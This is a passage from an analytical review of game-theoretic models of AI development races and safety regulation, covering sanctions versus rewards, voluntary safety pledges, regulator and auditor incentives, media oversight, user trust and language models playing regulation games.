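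p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a).

The selection threshold is its original 78% with no slowdown, and it falls to 67% at a slowdown of 0.75 and 60% at a slowdown of 1. At a slowdown of 1.5 it reaches 33%, the bottom of the dilemma zone. When a punisher meets an unsafe rival at that slowdown, neither can move, so nobody wins the prize. Punishers can still spread in the model because they finish normally when they race each other.

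The preprint gives a different condition, with the denominator s + 2Wr, where r is the number of rounds the race lasts. The journal version appears to repeat it. The denominator seems to be a misprint for s + 2W/r, which follows from the inequality just before the condition and leads to the formula above. With the condition as printed, the threshold in the 0.75 example would exceed 99.99%, and punishers would almost never spread.

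Even the correct threshold makes punishment look more effective than it is, because it compares punishers only with unsafe developers. Developers who are always safe but never punish earn as much as punishers when nobody is unsafe, so they can replace punishers by chance. Unsafe developers can then return, since nobody is left to slow them down. At a disaster probability of 70%, punishers who impose a slowdown of 0.75 pass the risk-dominance test, but a population of 100 developers is still calculated to be unsafe about 97% of the time at the weak imitation strength that Han and colleagues use (β = 0.01).

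### How punishment can suppress useful risks

Punishment is much more effective when it slows the punisher only a little. Suppose the punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to reduce an unsafe developer's speed by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes it and wins the whole prize. The punisher earns about 72 per round, including market income.

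A regulator would want punishers to win in the dilemma zone. But they also win when the probability of disaster is 20%, where two unsafe developers would get 61.6 each and two safe ones only 51. A punisher that enters an unsafe population earns more than the unsafe developers, so others copy it. Once everyone is a punisher, risk-taking no longer pays, but each developer gets 51 instead of the 61.6 they would get if all were unsafe.

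In Han and colleagues' simulations, sanctions lead to over-regulation in the innovation zone because punishers respond to any unsafe round, whatever the risk of disaster.

This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is always the outcome to promote. In a race, the behaviour to promote varies, so *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, by Han, Santos and colleagues, describes incentives as much harder to set correctly than in the usual cooperation games. Rules can also fail by being too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a different model, in which a weak minimum standard can make safety lower than it would be without regulation.

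The 20% race counts as over-regulated only if finishing early is valuable and a disaster would do little harm to people outside the race. The simulations also assume that a punished developer doesn't change its behaviour during the race. But in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who were behind took more risks. A sanction that puts a developer behind could therefore encourage unsafe work, at least if the developer can still catch up.

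### Speeding up a safe rival

A rewarder also works safely in every round. It raises a safe rival's speed by a fixed boost and gives up some of its own speed to do so. Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at 1 plus the boost minus the speed it gives up. A rewarder doesn't help unsafe rivals, which beat it as easily as they beat any other safe developer.

Rewards therefore help only through races between safe developers. A rewarder earns half the prize against another rewarder, but earns it faster than two ordinary safe developers would. Rewarders pass the risk-dominance test against unsafe developers when

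p_r > 1 − (1 + boost − cost)/(3s).

Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver, whereas punishment can help even when it slows both sides equally.

In one of the study's examples, the cost is 1.5 and the boost is 3. Two rewarders each move at speed 2.5, and the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. However, an always-safe developer can accept the boost without giving anything back. It then moves at speed 4 and earns about 401 per round, while the rewarder earns 1. Always-safe developers therefore replace rewarders almost as soon as rewarders have replaced unsafe developers.

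Rewarders still do some good before they disappear. They break up an unsafe population that developers who always act safely could hardly enter on their own, and they leave a safe population behind. Unsafe developers eventually return and the cycle restarts, but this can take a long time near the top of the dilemma zone. The population may therefore be safe most of the time even though it rarely consists of rewarders.

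The next table compares the incentives in a population of 100 developers with β = 0.01. It shows the calculated share of time the population is unsafe. Each row with an incentive includes always-safe and always-unsafe developers as well as punishers or rewarders.

| Incentive | Unsafe at 20% risk | Unsafe at 75% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% | 96% |
| Punishment: costs 0.75, slows rival by 0.75 | nearly 100% | 54% |
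| Punishment: costs 0.3, slows rival by 1 | 7% | under 1% |
| Reward: costs 0.3, speeds up rival by 1 | nearly 100% | 46% |
| Punishment: costs 1.5, slows rival by 3 | nearly 100% | 31% |
| Reward: costs 1.5, speeds up rival by 3 | nearly 100% | 20% |

At 75% risk, developers do better if they all act safely. Punishment that only slightly slows the punisher makes behaviour almost entirely safe, while a reward that slows the giver by the same amount and has an equally large effect leaves the population unsafe nearly half the time. Reward works better when using either incentive slows a developer much more. A developer that gives up 1.5 of its own speed to punish can't move at all, whereas two developers that each give up the same amount to reward the other finish quickly.

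Han and colleagues compare punishment and rewards over a wide range of costs and effects. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe work at least as well as rewards do, unless the incentive is expensive and its effect is much larger than its cost. In the compliance zone, neither changes the result, because safe work already prevails. When punishers and rewarders are simulated together, punishers displace rewarders because they accept the boost without returning it, and the outcome is much the same as with punishment alone.

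### Are rewards the better choice when the risk is unknown?

Rewards never suppressed beneficial risk-taking in these simulations, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when a regulator doesn't yet know how dangerous a technology is. They suggest strong sanctions when a regulator can establish early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology.

This advice leaves out the losses from failing to stop unsafe work. Suppose a regulator thinks a race is equally likely to have a disaster probability of 20% or 75%, and can encourage either of the cheap incentives in the table. Developers get an average payoff of about 51.8 at 20% risk and 50.9 at 75% with punishment, compared with 61.6 and 36.3 with rewards. Averaged across the two risks, punishment is slightly better, at 51.4 against 48.9. Rewards are better only if the regulator thinks the 20% race is at least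 60% likely. Counting harm to outsiders would favour punishment further.

The advice holds for expensive incentives. At 20% risk, neither the reward nor the sanction makes any difference, and at 75% the reward is more effective. Cheap rewards are harmless in the innovation zone partly because they are weak, so a regulator would need to know what each incentive costs and achieves before concluding that rewards are the cautious option.

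Unsafe work is also probably not the best outcome in the innovation zone once developers can help each other. Two developers that give each other the reward that takes little to give move at a speed of 1.7, faster than unsafe developers and without their risk. Each would get about 86 per round, while two unsafe developers would each get 61.6 at 20% risk and 77 with no risk. The population remains unsafe because developers that give rewards are easy to exploit.

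A public body could avoid that problem by paying for the help itself. If it raised every safe developer's speed by more than 0.5, safe developers would be faster than unsafe ones, so nobody would have a reason to cut corners. The public body would have to check who was working safely, and the study doesn't include such a scheme. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists arrangements that might serve a similar purpose, such as consortia of laboratories that share safety benchmarks and evaluation platforms. It also criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting such possibilities.

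Another weakness of both rewards and equal slowdowns is that they change how soon a developer wins the prize, but not who wins it. If developers care about their total payoff and not about finishing early, an unsafe developer still wins the whole prize against a punisher, only later. Ignoring market income, the selection threshold is then 67% regardless of the size of the reward or the equal slowdown, provided the slowdown doesn't stop the race altogether. Efficient punishment still works under these assumptions because it lets the safe developer win.

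### A pledge that developers can refuse

Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, writes that simple sanctions or rewards "could not fully address the issue" because early data on risk are scarce. He describes an alternative modelled in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). In this model, two developers can agree before a race to work safely throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and nobody may punish a developer that refuses.

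The model has five strategies, which the table gives descriptive names:

| Strategy | Pledges? | If there is an agreement | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledging punisher | Yes | Works safely and slows down a rival that breaks the agreement | Works unsafely |
| Pledging non-punisher | Yes | Works safely but leaves punishment to others | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
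| Safe refuser | No | – | Works safely |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Works unsafely |

Pledging may also slightly reduce a developer's payoff in each round. In the peer version, the punisher slows both the cheat and itself, as before. In the institutional version, a body outside the race slows the cheat, so no developer has to slow itself to enforce the agreement, and pledging punishers are unnecessary in the model.

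Han and colleagues compare pledges with unconditional punishment, which applies to all unsafe work. They interpret it as a system in which everyone has to pledge. When peer punishment is efficient (a cost of 0.3 and a slowdown of 1), unconditional punishment causes over-regulation in much of the innovation zone. When the cost and the slowdown are both 1, it leaves much of the dilemma zone unsafe.

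When pledges are available, open risk-takers dominate the innovation zone under both settings. Pledging punishers dominate the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe refusers dominate its upper part and the compliance zone. Some cheats survive when punishment is less efficient, because the punisher stops while the cheat continues at a speed of 0.5 and wins.

Han and colleagues also varied the cost and strength of punishment. When the probability of disaster was 60%, pledges reduced unsafe work for most combinations of cost and strength. At 75% and 90%, safe work dominated with or without pledges. The results were similar when developers responded ten times more strongly or more weakly to payoffs.

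Sanctions imposed by an institution produced much the same pattern. They suppressed useful risks in the innovation zone only when there were no pledges. Slowing offenders by 0.5 instead of 1 reduced this over-regulation, but it also made sanctions less effective in the dilemma zone. A slowdown of 0.5 only brings an unsafe developer down to the speed of a safe one, so if it starts after the first unsafe round, the unsafe developer keeps its half-step lead from that round, which is enough to win the prize.

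### Why the regulator doesn't need to know the risk

The pledge works because refusing it gives a developer no advantage over those who pledge. A developer that pledges doesn't work safely against an open risk-taker and lose the race. It works unsafely too, and they share the prize. These are the calculated payoffs per round, ignoring any cost of pledging:

| Disaster probability | Two pledgers | Pledger against open risk-taker (each) | Two open risk-takers |
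|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Pledgers and open risk-takers therefore differ only in what they earn against their own kind. Pledgers spread if two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, and open risk-takers spread if the unsafe pair does better. The selection threshold between the two strategies is the same as the collective threshold, about 34% with market income included, so there is no dilemma zone between them.

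A regulator can offer the same pledge in every race, since developers accept it where mutual safety benefits them and decline it elsewhere. This pattern doesn't depend on finishing early being valuable. If total payoffs matter instead, both thresholds fall below 1%, so the pledge still spreads exactly where developers gain from it.

Pledges can also help an industry that is already unsafe, even in the compliance zone. At a disaster probability of 90% and a β of 0.1, a single pledging developer has a calculated chance of about 1 in 7 of converting an unsafe population, compared with 1 in 6,600 for an always safe developer. The pledging developer loses nothing when it meets open risk-takers, and once a second developer pledges, both gain whenever they meet each other.

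The regulator can avoid estimating the risk only because the developers estimate it instead. In the model, they learn about it by copying whoever has earned the most, which requires a history of races and disasters. In a one-off race, they would have to judge the risk in advance. If the true disaster probability were 60% but they believed it was 20%, they would refuse the pledge and each get a payoff of 30.8 instead of 51. Developers may know more about their systems than a regulator does, but they can also be overconfident.

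Developers also accept the pledge for their own benefit, so a regulator that relied on pledges alone would get too little safety when a disaster would harm people outside the race.

### What the pledge depends on

Developers who pledge must be willing to work unsafely against those who refuse, which is an uncomfortable condition for a safety agreement. A company that cares about safety would have to cut corners even against a rival that intends to be careful but won't make a formal promise. At 60% risk, the pledging developer would get a payoff of 61 from such a race and the careful rival only 0.6.

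Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a version where these developers work safely with or without an agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the payoffs, because an open risk-taker would win the whole prize from such a developer and nobody could punish the risk-taker. The selection threshold between them would therefore return to 78%.

Han and colleagues stress that refusing to pledge must also carry no penalty. If a regulator sanctioned refusal as evidence of wrongdoing, the scheme would revert to unconditional punishment, with the same danger of over-regulation.

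Pledges must be enforced. In the simulations, the enforcer always notices a breach and acts in the next round. With less reliable checks, cheating would sometimes be worthwhile. Suppose everyone has pledged, and the institution slows any cheater it catches enough to make that cheater lose the race. At a disaster probability of 60%, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught at the start is above about 17%. At 40%, that chance has to be about 45%. If market income is ignored, a 50% chance is enough anywhere in the dilemma zone, whatever the speed advantage. The institution therefore doesn't need to know the exact risk to choose an adequate level of inspection, but its sanction must be strong enough to make the cheater lose.

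Han and colleagues suggest that developers could use ordinary legal contracts, which would need less new law than agreements to share exceptional profits with society. But the sanction in the model is an immediate loss of speed, while a court would more likely award compensation after the race. In a short race, a payment based on lost sales would be far too small to deter a breach. The contract would have to put much of the prize at stake, and the parties would have to trust the court to enforce it against a winner that dominated its field. For a race between countries, Han and colleagues expect that an international institution would have to do the enforcing.

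The model also covers only agreements between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. If everyone in a race had to sign before the agreement took effect, one refusal would release all the others. With five developers who are each 90% likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is 59%, and with ten it falls to 35%. An agreement could instead take effect without the refusers, but its members would then be working safely against an unsafe rival, which would win a winner-takes-all race.

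## What if the regulator fails to enforce?

The race model and the pledge scheme both take the detection of unsafe work as given. Real inspections cost money, and an agency or auditing firm may be better off skipping them. Several newer models therefore make the regulator a player with its own payoffs.

### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators, with one member of each in every game. The user chooses whether to trust and adopt an AI product, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to pay to enforce them. Strategies spread by imitation within each population, as in the race model. The developers do not race each other, so their only reason to ignore the rules is the cost of complying.

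In the standard example, adoption of a safe product is worth 4 to the user, 4 to the developer in sales and 4 to the regulator in funding, which depends on adoption. Compliance costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5 and spends a further 0.5 on doing so. An unsafe product gives the user only a fraction ε of the normal benefit, and the fraction can be negative. With ε at −0.1, the payoffs when the user adopts are:

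| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Does not comply | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Does not comply | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a complying developer and an enforcing regulator still bear their costs of 0.5.

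The regulator has a higher payoff from not enforcing, whatever developers and users do. Without enforcement, developers have no reason to comply, and users who would be harmed by an unsafe product do not adopt. A heavier fine makes no difference, because no regulator would impose it. If unsafe products still benefit users somewhat (ε above zero), users adopt them and developers keep making them.

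### Why rewards for catching offenders lead to cycles

Alalawi and colleagues first try a government reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, a regulator facing an unsafe developer gets a payoff of 5 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing. If the developer complies, the regulator can't earn the reward, so it still gets more by not enforcing (4 against 3.5).

This produces a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators benefit from enforcing the rules, so they start doing so. Developers then comply to avoid the fine. With few offenders left, regulators stop enforcing, and developers soon return to unsafe development.

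The payoffs determine the averages around which behaviour cycles. When all users adopt and the populations are very large, they are

share of developers complying = 1 − enforcement cost / (reward − cost of punishing)

share of regulators enforcing = compliance cost / fine.

In the example, two-thirds of developers comply on average and one-third of regulators enforce. The fine affects only the average level of enforcement, so doubling it to 3 would halve the share of regulators that enforce and leave average compliance at two-thirds. Regulators would enforce less once the heavier fine deterred developers. However, with only 100 members in each population and unsafe products still worth 0.8 to users, doubling the fine raises calculated compliance from 66% to 73%. A larger reward also raises compliance, but further gains become increasingly expensive. To reach 95%, the government would have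 to pay 10.5 per catch, seven times the original fine of 1.5.

Users may not stay through periods of low compliance. In very large populations that start out trusting, users lose a little in these periods and gain much more when compliance is high, so adoption can survive. In populations of 100 with rare experiments, there are times when all developers are unsafe, and users then leave. With β = 0.1 and ε = −0.1, there is no adoption, compliance or enforcement for a calculated 91% of the time. Alalawi and colleagues also report that trust does not evolve in this case. Their preprint lists universal trust and compliance without enforcement as a stable outcome, but this seems to be a mistake, since under their formulas any developer would gain 0.5 by dropping its precautions.

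### What changes if users watch the regulator?

In Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy, which needs no reward, users can see which regulators enforce and adopt a product only if its regulator does. A regulator that doesn't enforce gets nothing, because nobody adopts, while one that enforces gets 3.5 from a complying developer. The state where all users trust, all developers comply and all regulators enforce is stable if enforcement costs less than the funding it brings in (0.5 against 4) and compliance costs less than the fine (0.5 against 1.5). In populations of 100, with the reward still at 2, this conditional adoption raises the calculated share of time spent in that state from about 2% to over 99%.

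The remedy fails when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 even if everyone adopts. Users who insist on enforcement then also miss out on products that would have been useful without it. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for the most advanced AI, since evaluators need the same computing power and expertise as developers. They suggest that governments subsidise promising evaluators, and that evaluators announce their planned tests so that users can judge how reliable they are.

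The result depends heavily on how the regulator is funded. An agency with a fixed public budget would receive its payoff of 4 whether or not users adopted, so enforcing would again lower its payoff by 0.5 and bring it no benefit. The result also requires that the users be the people at risk. If a product endangers bystanders, its users have little reason to avoid it when enforcement lapses.

### How should a government pay auditors?

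A government that leaves inspections to private firms must decide what to pay them for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds auditors to the short race. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, which leaves it 1 unit worse off. An auditor that has invested detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while other auditors never do. Companies see whether their auditor has invested before they choose how to work. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the auditor has invested. A company caught working unsafely must slow down to half the speed of safe work.

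Good auditors are enough to deter unsafe work in the standard example, where the speed advantage is 1.5 and the probability of disaster is 60%. By the published formulas, a company with a safe rival gets 49 per round if it is safe and 36 if it is unsafe. With an unsafe rival, it gets 39 if it is safe and 25 if it is unsafe. The formula for the 36 seems to omit the speed advantage, but including it raises the figure to 44, which is still less than 49.

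The government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. The next table shows what an auditor earns under different schemes for paying it 1.2 per company, when companies are safe only under a good auditor. Bova and colleagues do not study the scheme in the last row, so that row is an additional calculation.

| The government pays | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
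| For catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Every auditor, but takes the money back if an unsafe company slipped through | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only if the audit finds nothing wrong | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under a flat payment, a poor auditor earns more than a good one by the full cost of the investment. Paying auditors for each company they catch also fails, because companies behave well under a good auditor, who then has nobody to catch. The same kind of reward does produce periods of enforcement in Alalawi and colleagues' model, because developers there don't know in advance whether their regulator will enforce. Bova and colleagues assume that companies do know, and find that auditors stop investing and companies behave as if there were no auditing.

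Paying only for clean audits is no better than a flat payment, because a poor auditor never finds anything and so always gets paid. Auditors can have a similar incentive without any government payment, if companies prefer auditors who pass them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this concern about recent US state schemes in which developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers.

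Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive", which pays every auditor except those that let an unsafe company through. It treats auditing as a deterrent that needs funding even when no company is misbehaving. If poor auditors detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor, which is 1 in the example.

This scheme also requires the government to check the auditors. If it discovers only some of the unsafe companies they miss, a poor auditor often keeps its payment. With the same payoffs, an auditor then gains from investing only if the payment multiplied by the government's chance of discovery is more than 1. At a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the failures, and at a payment of 5, more than 20%. Governments therefore cannot leave the whole task to auditors, and Bova and colleagues agree that vigilant incentives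 require a government with a strong capacity to monitor the market.

It is harder to get auditors to start investing in good auditing than to keep them investing. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor often misses an unsafe company and has to return the payment, so it loses about 0.57 on average, while a poor auditor breaks even. A larger payment would solve this, but it would also keep auditors investing in races where the risk is low, leading to over-regulation in the race model's sense. At the moderate payment, auditors invest mostly in the dilemma zone. For this reason, Bova and colleagues find that private auditors with vigilant incentives balance risk reduction and over-regulation better than direct government regulation does.

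*Both eyes open* simulates 50 auditors and 50 companies. The journal version (Bova 2024) reports that cutting the auditors to 10 does not affect the results, but cutting the companies to 10 weakens the benefits. This is a reason for caution in applying the results to frontier AI, where there are even fewer companies.

### Can the press replace the regulator?

Users who adopt a product only when the regulator is reliable need a way to find out whether it is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, to Alalawi and colleagues' model. A commentator can either pay to investigate and then give a correct recommendation, or skip the investigation and be wrong with some probability. Correct recommendations improve its reputation and wrong ones damage it. In one version of the model commentators investigate developers, and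 in the other they investigate regulators.

If commentators always report accurately on developers, then users follow their advice and developers comply without regulators having to enforce. A developer that skips precautions saves 0.5 but loses a sale worth 4, which is a much stronger deterrent than the fine of 1.5. Accurate reporting on regulators gives much the same results as users watching regulators themselves, so it still works only if enforcement is cheap.

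When commentators choose whether to investigate, and users follow their advice, investigation pays if

probability of being wrong without it × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

If a commentator has a 50% chance of error, and gains 1 in reputation for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs no more than 1. If investigating costs 5, the reputational gain and loss must add up to more than 10 to justify it. Balabanova and colleagues find that when these reputational stakes are low, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

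The press probably could not step in where regulation is too expensive. If a regulator needs costly tests to find out whether an AI system is safe, so does a journalist. The model also assumes that the chance of error stays the same however developers behave. But if nearly all products were safe, a commentator could recommend everything without investigating and nearly always be right. Once investigation had worked, commentators would lose their incentive to continue, as do regulators whose rewards depend on catching offenders.

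### Trust that builds up over repeated use

People use the same AI system many times, and can check its work at first and less often later. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less. They pair users with developers for ten rounds. A developer is either safe or unsafe throughout, and the regulator is only a fixed penalty for unsafe products. Users follow one of five strategies:

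- always adopt, without checking;
- never adopt;
- adopt at first, check every round, and carry on only if the developer proves safe;
- do the same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time;
- do the same as the constant checker, but after three unsafe rounds give up and check only a quarter of the time in case the developer improves.

In each round of the standard example, both sides gain 4 from adoption, the developer loses 0.5 by working safely, and the user loses 0.8 if the product is unsafe. Against a user who checks, an unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and earns about 0.4 per round, compared with 3.5 for a safe developer. Checking therefore deters unsafe work even if the official penalty is only 0.1. But once developers are safe, checking only lowers a user's payoff, so it declines. Against users who never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round,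 more than a safe one, so unsafe work returns.

The outcome depends on how much it costs users to check developers. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations with a penalty of 0.1, developers end up safe when this cost is low. At a cost of 0.5, they alternate between mostly safe and mostly unsafe. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and users then abandon the product. Checking less often after three safe rounds cuts the cost of checking a safe developer by about half over the ten rounds. In the simulations with populations of 100, such trust-based strategies raised adoption at every checking cost.

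If users are already adopting, a penalty above 0.5, the cost of safety, keeps developers safe even if nobody checks. The penalty does not change a market in which developers are unsafe and users stay away, because safe work would cost a developer 0.5 and bring no sales, and the penalty applies only to products that somebody uses. Bashir and colleagues find that this outcome is stable whenever unsafe products do net harm to users, so even a penalty above 0.5 may not bring users back if it is introduced after they have lost trust.

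### When language models play the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, developer and regulator, with payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' game-theoretic model. All three players in a game ran on the same language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral's Mistral Large. Each player received a description of the game, written from a template, that gave its role and the payoffs. The players could not communicate, and games lasted either one round or ten. Balabanova and colleagues also had the same two language models play one round of their four-player game with commentators.

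The single-round games compare with the evolutionary predictions roughly as follows:

| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users watch the regulator, cheap enforcement | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Mostly as in theory | No trust, compliance or enforcement |
| Users watch the regulator, costly enforcement | Little lasting compliance | Mostly trust and compliance | No trust, compliance or enforcement |
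| Users do not watch, costly enforcement | Mostly neither compliance nor enforcement | Little trust, but regulators often enforce | Mostly trust, compliance and enforcement |

Letting users watch the regulator therefore made GPT-4o players more cooperative and Mistral players less so, although the payoffs were identical.

When GPT-4o agents played the game for ten rounds, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large agents, cooperation and trust fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues note that in other games, repetition usually makes cooperation more frequent.

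They also gave one player at a time a personality, for example by making the user risk-averse, the developer aggressive or the regulator strict. The games lasted a single round, users watched the regulator, enforcement was cheap and unsafe products were harmful. The theory predicts almost universal trust and compliance under these conditions, but with few exceptions, both language models mostly produced no trust, no compliance and no enforcement. GPT-4o had previously matched the theory in this setting, so a short description of one player's character was enough to overturn the result, even though no one's payoffs changed.

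Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the language models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data, including distrust of institutions. They compared the language models with theory, not with people, so a departure from the theory could be due to a weakness in the theory or a quirk of the language model. If two language models behave differently in the same game, at least one of them is a poor guide to how people would behave.

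Such experiments can show how a particular language model might respond if an agency or a company asked it for advice on enforcement, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large date from 2024 and newer models may behave differently. They are also a cheap way to check whether a result holds when the wording changes, before anyone pays human participants. They are weak evidence about real firms and agencies. A developer that skips safety work saves money and answers to investors and courts, and an agency has a budget, staff and political superiors, but the language model is only given numbers that represent these things. Repeated runs of one model also don't reproduce the differences between organisations.

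### A rule that nobody can enforce yet

In Alalawi and colleagues' example, a developer complies only if the chance of a fine is above one-third. If every regulator tried to enforce the rules but could detect only 20% of breaches, the fine would have to exceed 2.5 to have any effect, compared with 0.5 if they detected every breach. At a detection rate of 5%, it would have to exceed 10. If regulators could detect nothing, no fine would change any developer's best choice.

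Partial detection can be almost as ineffective as no detection. In the standard auditing example, safe work becomes risk-dominant only when auditors detect about 42% of unsafe companies. This figure includes the speed advantage, which the original formula omits. Raising detection from zero to a quarter lowers the profits of unsafe companies, but imitation still favours unsafe work.

An unenforced rule can also do harm. Bova and colleagues warn that complacent auditors would give a false impression of safety. Users who believe the rule is enforced might adopt products they would otherwise avoid, and in Alalawi and colleagues' model each such user loses 0.4 in payoff.

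These models leave out some reasons to legislate early. Companies may start to comply because they expect inspections later, whereas the players in most of these models respond to past or present payoffs. A law may also make it possible to detect breaches, by funding an agency, requiring developers to register their systems or giving inspectors access to them. Such provisions can be worth adopting before any fine is credible, because they raise the detection rate that the fine depends on.

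## At what moment should rules arrive?

If regulators impose a safety rule before anyone knows whether a technology is dangerous, they may burden a harmless one, but if they wait until the danger is plain, the damage may already be done. A two-stage example quantifies this choice.

Suppose a regulator thinks a technology is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A rule now would prevent the harm but cause a loss of 10 if the technology is harmless, so its expected loss is 5. If the regulator waits, it will learn the truth and can regulate only if the technology is harmful. But in the meantime, a harmful technology has probability q of causing a loss of 100. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 50 × q, and acting now is better when q exceeds 10%.

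If h is the probability that the technology is harmful, acting now is better when

q > ((1 − h) / h) × (waste / loss).

With only a 10% probability of harm, q would have to exceed 90%. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, a q of 9% would again be enough.

A race that ends sooner raises q because it leaves less time to learn and legislate. Suppose that learning the truth and passing a law take a year, and that a harmful technology is equally likely to cause its loss at any point in the race. In a ten-year race, q is 10% and the regulator is indifferent. In an 18-month race, q is 67% and waiting costs more than six times as much as acting. The Collingridge dilemma is therefore hardest to escape when development is fast. (The race model of Han and colleagues can't represent this, because its horizon is a fixed parameter and not a countdown.)

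Two assumptions favour early action here. The first is that the regulator repeals the rule once the technology proves harmless. If it kept the rule and the waste grew to 50, q would have to exceed 50% to justify acting early. The second is that people will learn whether the technology is harmful with or without the rule, whereas a complete ban might prevent them from finding out.

### Learning while a technology spreads

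Regulators can also allow some uses of a technology and hold back others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast a technology should spread while society is still learning about its harms. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and that firms adopt too fast without regulation.

A simplified example, which is not their model, shows why. Many industries could use a new technology that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If it is harmless, each industry gains 10 a year from using it. If it is harmful, there is a 20% chance each year that the harm appears, and every industry using it then suffers an irreversible loss. An industry should adopt the technology immediately only if its possible loss is below 50.

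Each year without harm makes the technology look safer. After five such years, the probability that it is harmful has fallen from 50% to 25%, and industries with possible losses of up to 153 should adopt it. After ten years, the limit rises to 466. Adoption therefore begins in the industries with the smallest possible losses and speeds up as confidence grows.

Irreversibility matters because an industry that waits a year gives up only that year's gains, while the harm is permanent. If industries could recover 80% of their losses by withdrawing the technology, the initial limit would be 250 instead of 50.

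A firm that bears only a fifth of the damage also behaves as if the limit were 250. It would immediately adopt uses that society should wait about seven years to adopt. Early adopters also teach everyone else about the technology without being paid for it, which works in the opposite direction, but this helps little if others learn that the damage is permanent.

### How far do two firms go before they stop?

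*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms racing to develop a dangerous technology. Both advance at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does.

While at least one firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already, depends on the most advanced technology. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

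The stopping rule is simplest when a firm's profits are proportional to

e^(α × own technology − β × rival's technology).

Another moment of development raises all of a firm's future profits at the rate α and exposes them to loss at the hazard rate λ. A firm whose rival has stopped therefore stops too once λ reaches α. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop earlier, when λ reaches α − β, because each would take into account the damage its progress does to the other's profits.

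Suppose α is 50% a year, β is 25%, and the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at 40% a year. The firms then stop after 4.0 years, having run a 63% risk of disaster. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop after 2.3 years, with a 31% risk. At a discount rate of 10%, the race is worth 10.5 times a firm's initial annual profit, barely more than the 10 times it would get by stopping immediately, while the joint stop is worth 12.0 times.

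The firms do at least stop. A firm that stops at 4.0 years knows that its rival will see this and, as the only firm continuing, will prefer to stop too. The players in Tan's suicide region, by contrast, take it as given that their rival will deploy. With other profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh can only place the stopping point between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm with no competition would stop, and the upper limit is where a firm would stop if it assumed that an equally advanced rival would advance no further.

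In this example, a rule that made both firms stop at 2.3 years would work equally well whether it arrived now or in two years. A rule that arrived after three years should stop both firms immediately. It would spare them a further 34% risk, but they would already have run a 44% risk. A rule that arrived after four years would change nothing.

These dates depend on stopping being enough to remove the danger. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at the level the technology has reached. A firm then stops only when

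α ≤ (rate of increase in λ) / (r + λ),

where r is the discount rate. What restrains a firm is now how fast the risk is growing, not how large it is. A severe but steady hazard cannot stop the race, and a higher one can prolong it, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. The next table applies both versions to the example.

| | Firms stop on their own after | Best joint stop |
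|---|---|---|
| Danger ends when development stops | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Danger remains | Never | 1.3 years |

If existing systems stay dangerous, a rule has to arrive a year earlier, and regulators can no longer rely on firms to stop without one.

### What if nobody notices that a firm has stopped?

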